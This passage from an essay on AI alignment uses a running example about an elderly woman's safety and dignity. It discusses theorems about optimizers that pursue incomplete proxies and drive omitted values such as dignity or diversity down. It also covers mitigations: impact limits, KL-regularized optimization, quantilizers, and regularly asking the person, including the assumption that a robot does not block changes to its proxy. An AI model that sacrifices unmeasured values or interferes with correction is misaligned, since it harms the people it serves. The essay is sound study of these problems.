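Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement and no attribute can fall below 0, the robot pushes these two to about 7.1 each and the others to 0, for a total of 14.1. A site that started with 7 each of diversity and well-being and 1 each of the others would therefore drop from a total of 16 to 14.1.

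The main theorem is about how far utility can fall when a robot optimizes an incomplete proxy. For any level of utility u, consider the states that are feasible, ignoring the lower bounds, and at least as good as u. If this set is *compact* for every u, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy and every u, the robot will bring utility down to u or below when the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough.

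Neth shows why that proviso matters in *Against Proxy Optimization*. In one of his examples, utility is x + y, neither attribute can be negative, and $2^x + 2^y$ can be at most 20. A robot that maximizes only x ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0. If it started at (3, 3), utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it started at (2, 2), utility rises from 4 to about 4.25, because x gains about 2.25 while y loses only 2. Neth also shows that compactness fails for any utility with a lowest possible value. The family's utility is never below 0, so the main theorem doesn't apply to it.

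Neth proposes a condition that doesn't have this problem, *Actual Balance*. It requires that some omitted attribute is now above its minimum, and that every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Together with the first theorem, this implies that any state the robot's process settles on is worse than the starting point. The family meets the condition if we treat the probabilities of safety and dignity as attributes, because the present situation is worth 2.0 and no situation in which she is certain to lose her dignity is worth more than 1.

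It remains doubtful whether dignity competes with the things the system is trying to increase. Rails make her safer without reducing her dignity. The lock is attractive only because it saves money, and the theorem assumes that such savings are always available and always count. The theorem also does not show how long the decline takes.

Even a proxy that includes every attribute can fail. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies proxies that increase in all the right attributes but weigh them differently than the person does. If the set of feasible states is bounded, then for every state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some proxy of this kind leads a sufficiently powerful optimizer there, however little the person values that state. For example, a restaurant's AI system that optimizes for both the number of meals and customer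 satisfaction might sacrifice satisfaction completely.

Even if someone found a counterpart for D in L, the family would still have to choose the right weights. A system that maximized 2S + D would score moving at 2.1 and staying at 1.6, so it would move her. But the theorem shows only that harmful weights exist. Cross and colleagues say that estimating how likely they are would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce.

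Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure how much a designer would have to communicate. Let $r^*$ be the true value of outcomes and $\hat r$ the fixed objective given to a highly capable agent. If the result is to be acceptable on average, then

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big)$$

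The left side is the number of bits of information that $\hat r$ carries about $r^*$. On the right, $V^\dagger$ is the lowest acceptable average value, and v is slightly above the average value of optimizing an arbitrary objective. The divergence compares two coin flips that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and v. Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent can bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The factor α is the highest of these averages. A small α raises the bound because the designer has to identify many safe outcomes in case most turn out to be unattainable.

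With $V^\dagger$ = 0.5, v = 0.01 and α = one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far greater, because describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes. Their theorem also assumes that one outcome's value gives no information about any other's. They relax this by grouping outcomes of equal value, but they still treat the groups as independent, even though a family that objects to a locked front door will probably object to a locked garden gate too.

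### Bounds without an estimate

Some choices are possible with very little information about D. Let p be the probability that the woman keeps her dignity if she moves, and q the probability if she stays. Moving is worth 0.9 + 2p and staying 0.4 + 2q. If the family knows nothing about p and q, moving is worth between 0.9 and 2.9, and staying between 0.4 and 2.4. The ranges overlap, so neither option is certain to be better.

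The bounds do reduce the question to one number. Staying is better exactly when

$$q - p > 0.25$$

The difference is 0.5 in the family's model and 1 in the daughter's, so staying is the better choice in both. In the son's model it is 0, so moving is better. Choosing only requires knowing whether the difference is above or below 0.25, not the exact value of D.

L can narrow the range if the family accepts one more assumption. For a woman who is safe, L gives C = 1 a probability of 0.82 at home and 0.62 in the care home. The assumption is that the move affects what she says only through her safety and dignity, and that, if she is safe, dignity raises the probability of C = 1 by the same amount w in both places. Then w(q − p) = 0.2, so q − p = 0.2/w. Since w is at most 1, the difference is at least 0.2, just short of what the family needs. If they are also confident that w is below 0.8, staying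 is better. The son would reject this argument because he thinks people in care homes complain more regardless of their safety or dignity.

Comparing ranges can also waste information. Doing nothing at home is worth between 0.4 and 2.4, and fitting rails is worth between 1 and 3 before costs. These ranges also overlap, but rails are better by 0.6 for any q. The family should therefore compare two actions under one set of beliefs at a time, rather than the best case of one with the worst case of the other.

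### Rules for choosing between ranges

When the bounds don't settle a choice, the family needs a rule. One such rule is *maximin*, which picks the action with the best worst case. If nothing is known about D, the worst case for every action is that she loses her dignity. Moving then scores 0.9 and staying 0.4, so the family would move her under maximin, just as they would if they didn't care about her dignity. Rails and the lock both score 1 before costs, so maximin favors the lock because it is cheaper.

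With real bounds, maximin does take her dignity into account. If the family is sure that p is between 0.1 and 0.7 and q is between 0.6 and 0.9, the worst case is 1.1 for moving and 1.6 for staying.

The rule can also be far too cautious. Suppose the family knows that she has a 0.8 probability of keeping her dignity as things are, but cannot bound the effect of any change. Leaving things alone is worth 2.0 for certain, and the worst case for rails is 1, so maximin rules out the rails. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove an extreme version of this. If their robot might make a tiny improvement in the proxy while greatly reducing an omitted attribute, the maximin choice is to switch it off immediately, for a gain of zero.

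With a *partial order*, the family prefers one action to another only if it is better under every set of beliefs they consider possible. Otherwise they leave the two unranked instead of comparing their worst cases. The family prefers adding rails to doing nothing, but they don't rank moving against staying if p and q could take any value.

This rule can leave the system unable to decide between options. The woman has to live somewhere in the meantime, so a system that waits for a ranking has in effect chosen to leave her where she is. If the system may instead pick any unranked option, a series of permitted moves can leave her worse off. It may move her from a home with rails to care, because the two are unranked, and later from care to a home without rails, because those two are also unranked. She is then certain to be 0.6 worse off than at the start. To prevent this, the system has to remember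 which options it gave up.

A partial order also doesn't remove the need for D. In a comment on *The Pointers Problem*, a reader argued that people have no unique set of values for an AI system to find. Wentworth agreed that human values are probably a partial order, but replied that the order still depends on latent variables in the person's model. One can think of a partial order as a committee whose members each have a complete ranking, and every member then has the original problem. In the running example, the family, the daughter and the son could form this committee and act only when all three agree. All three still use S + 2D, and L still has no D to put into that formula.

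### Limiting what the system changes

Another approach is to leave the value function incomplete and restrict the system's side effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the system keeps every omitted attribute at its present value, and the proxy equals the true utility with those attributes held fixed, then any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. They add that it is hard to make a system avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

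The difficulty is greater for an unmapped variable D, because nobody can tell the system to hold it fixed. A designer can only limit the system's changes to the remainder variables, such as the state of the front door, the number of visitors and when the woman goes out. This protects D if D depends only on A, on remainder variables that the limit covers, and on noise that the system doesn't affect, because an action that changes neither A nor those remainder variables then doesn't change the distribution of D.

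Dignity may also depend on things that L doesn't record. If a workman fits the rails without asking her, the state of L may be the same as if he had asked, but she may feel that strangers now run her house. The noise test can't identify such gaps, because it gives no information about D.

A limit on change also requires a way to measure change. Rails alter the walls of several rooms, whereas the lock alters one door, so a system that counted altered objects would prefer the lock. If the measure included later consequences, such as the walks she no longer takes, the system might prefer the rails. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to penalize differences from how the world would probably have been if the AI system had never existed. This penalty would treat her moving to a care home as a very large change, even if the move were good for her. If her dignity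 is already declining, it would also discourage the system from stopping the decline.

Designers can also limit how hard the system optimizes. Marklund and colleagues analyse an agent that weighs its objective against the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a starting policy, so that it pays a price for departing from that policy. If the starting policy takes action a with probability $P_0(a)$ and the system's estimate of the action's value is $\hat r(a)$, the result is

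$$P(a) \propto P_0(a)\, e^{\lambda \hat r(a)}$$

where λ is the optimization pressure. To apply this to the running example, suppose that among similar families at home, 50 percent do nothing, 45 percent fit rails and 5 percent lock the door. With the costs given earlier, the averages are:

| λ | Probability of locking the door | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 2.14 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 2.17 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 1.98 |
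| 30 | 0.91 | 1.26 |

A little pressure shifts families from doing nothing to fitting rails, and more shifts them to the lock. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, however few bits the designer communicates, some objective can beat the starting policy at a suitable λ. But the theorem doesn't give a way to find that λ, and the gain in this example is small.

Cross and colleagues recommend a related design, the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from a top fraction of actions. A quantilizer that draws from the top half of the families' usual choices would fit rails nine times out of ten, with an average value of 2.275, but one that draws from the top 5 percent would always lock the door. Both designs rely on past families having rarely chosen the lock, and therefore on people having already taken dignity into account.

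### Asking the person

The most direct way to learn about D is to ask the woman. Suppose she spends a trial week in the care home, and she keeps her dignity that week only if she would also keep it after moving, and loses it only if she would lose it after moving. In the family's model, the probability that she keeps it is 0.3. If the family could observe D perfectly, they would move her if she kept her dignity, which is worth 2.9, and keep her at home otherwise, which is worth 2.0. The average is 0.3 × 2.9 + 0.7 × 2.0 = 2.27, so the trial is worth 0.27 more than deciding now.

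They can't observe D, but they can ask whether she felt that people treated her with respect. Let r be the probability that her answer is correct, whether or not she kept her dignity. If r = 0.9, the trial is worth 0.17. If r is below about 0.74, the trial is worth nothing, because even a yes wouldn't make moving the better choice. A more general remark, such as that she is content, wouldn't be enough either, because it raises the expected value of moving only to about 1.85.

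So the value of asking her depends on whether she can perceive the effect. She will notice a locked door the first time she tries to go out. She may never notice a hidden camera in the bathroom, and if the family thinks it takes away her dignity, her honest answer will be wrong. Sedation would affect both her dignity and her ability to report on it.

The wording of the question matters too. If the system asks whether she would like to be safe at home, she will say yes, and that answer covers both the rails and the lock. The system therefore has to describe the realization it intends to use. But L has no variable for dignity, so the system has no particular reason to mention the lock among thousands of other details, and she cannot object to a lock she hasn't heard about.

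Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how much regular questions could achieve under favourable conditions. At fixed intervals, the person sees the state of the world and can give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility of a small increase divided by its cost in resources. If the proxy always contains the most sensitive attributes, and the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough between questions, each step is an improvement until the most valuable omitted attribute is as sensitive as those in the proxy. If the proxy instead contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others fixed, the process converges to the best feasible state. (These results also assume diminishing returns, and that the robot doesn't interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy.)

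Neth objects that the person would have to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, even though the proxy was used because measurement is difficult. He considers a weaker procedure in which the person knows only whether things are getting better or worse, and stops the robot when they get worse. This doesn't guarantee an improvement, since things may get worse immediately, but it requires much less of the person.

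Even this requires her to notice the decline while it can still be undone. If the family has sold her house by the time she says the care home was a mistake, her answer is informative but comes too late. A trial stay avoids this because the family can ask her before selling the house. Marklund and colleagues' bound assumes an objective fixed in advance, so it doesn't apply to an agent that keeps asking. They leave open when continual questions would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.
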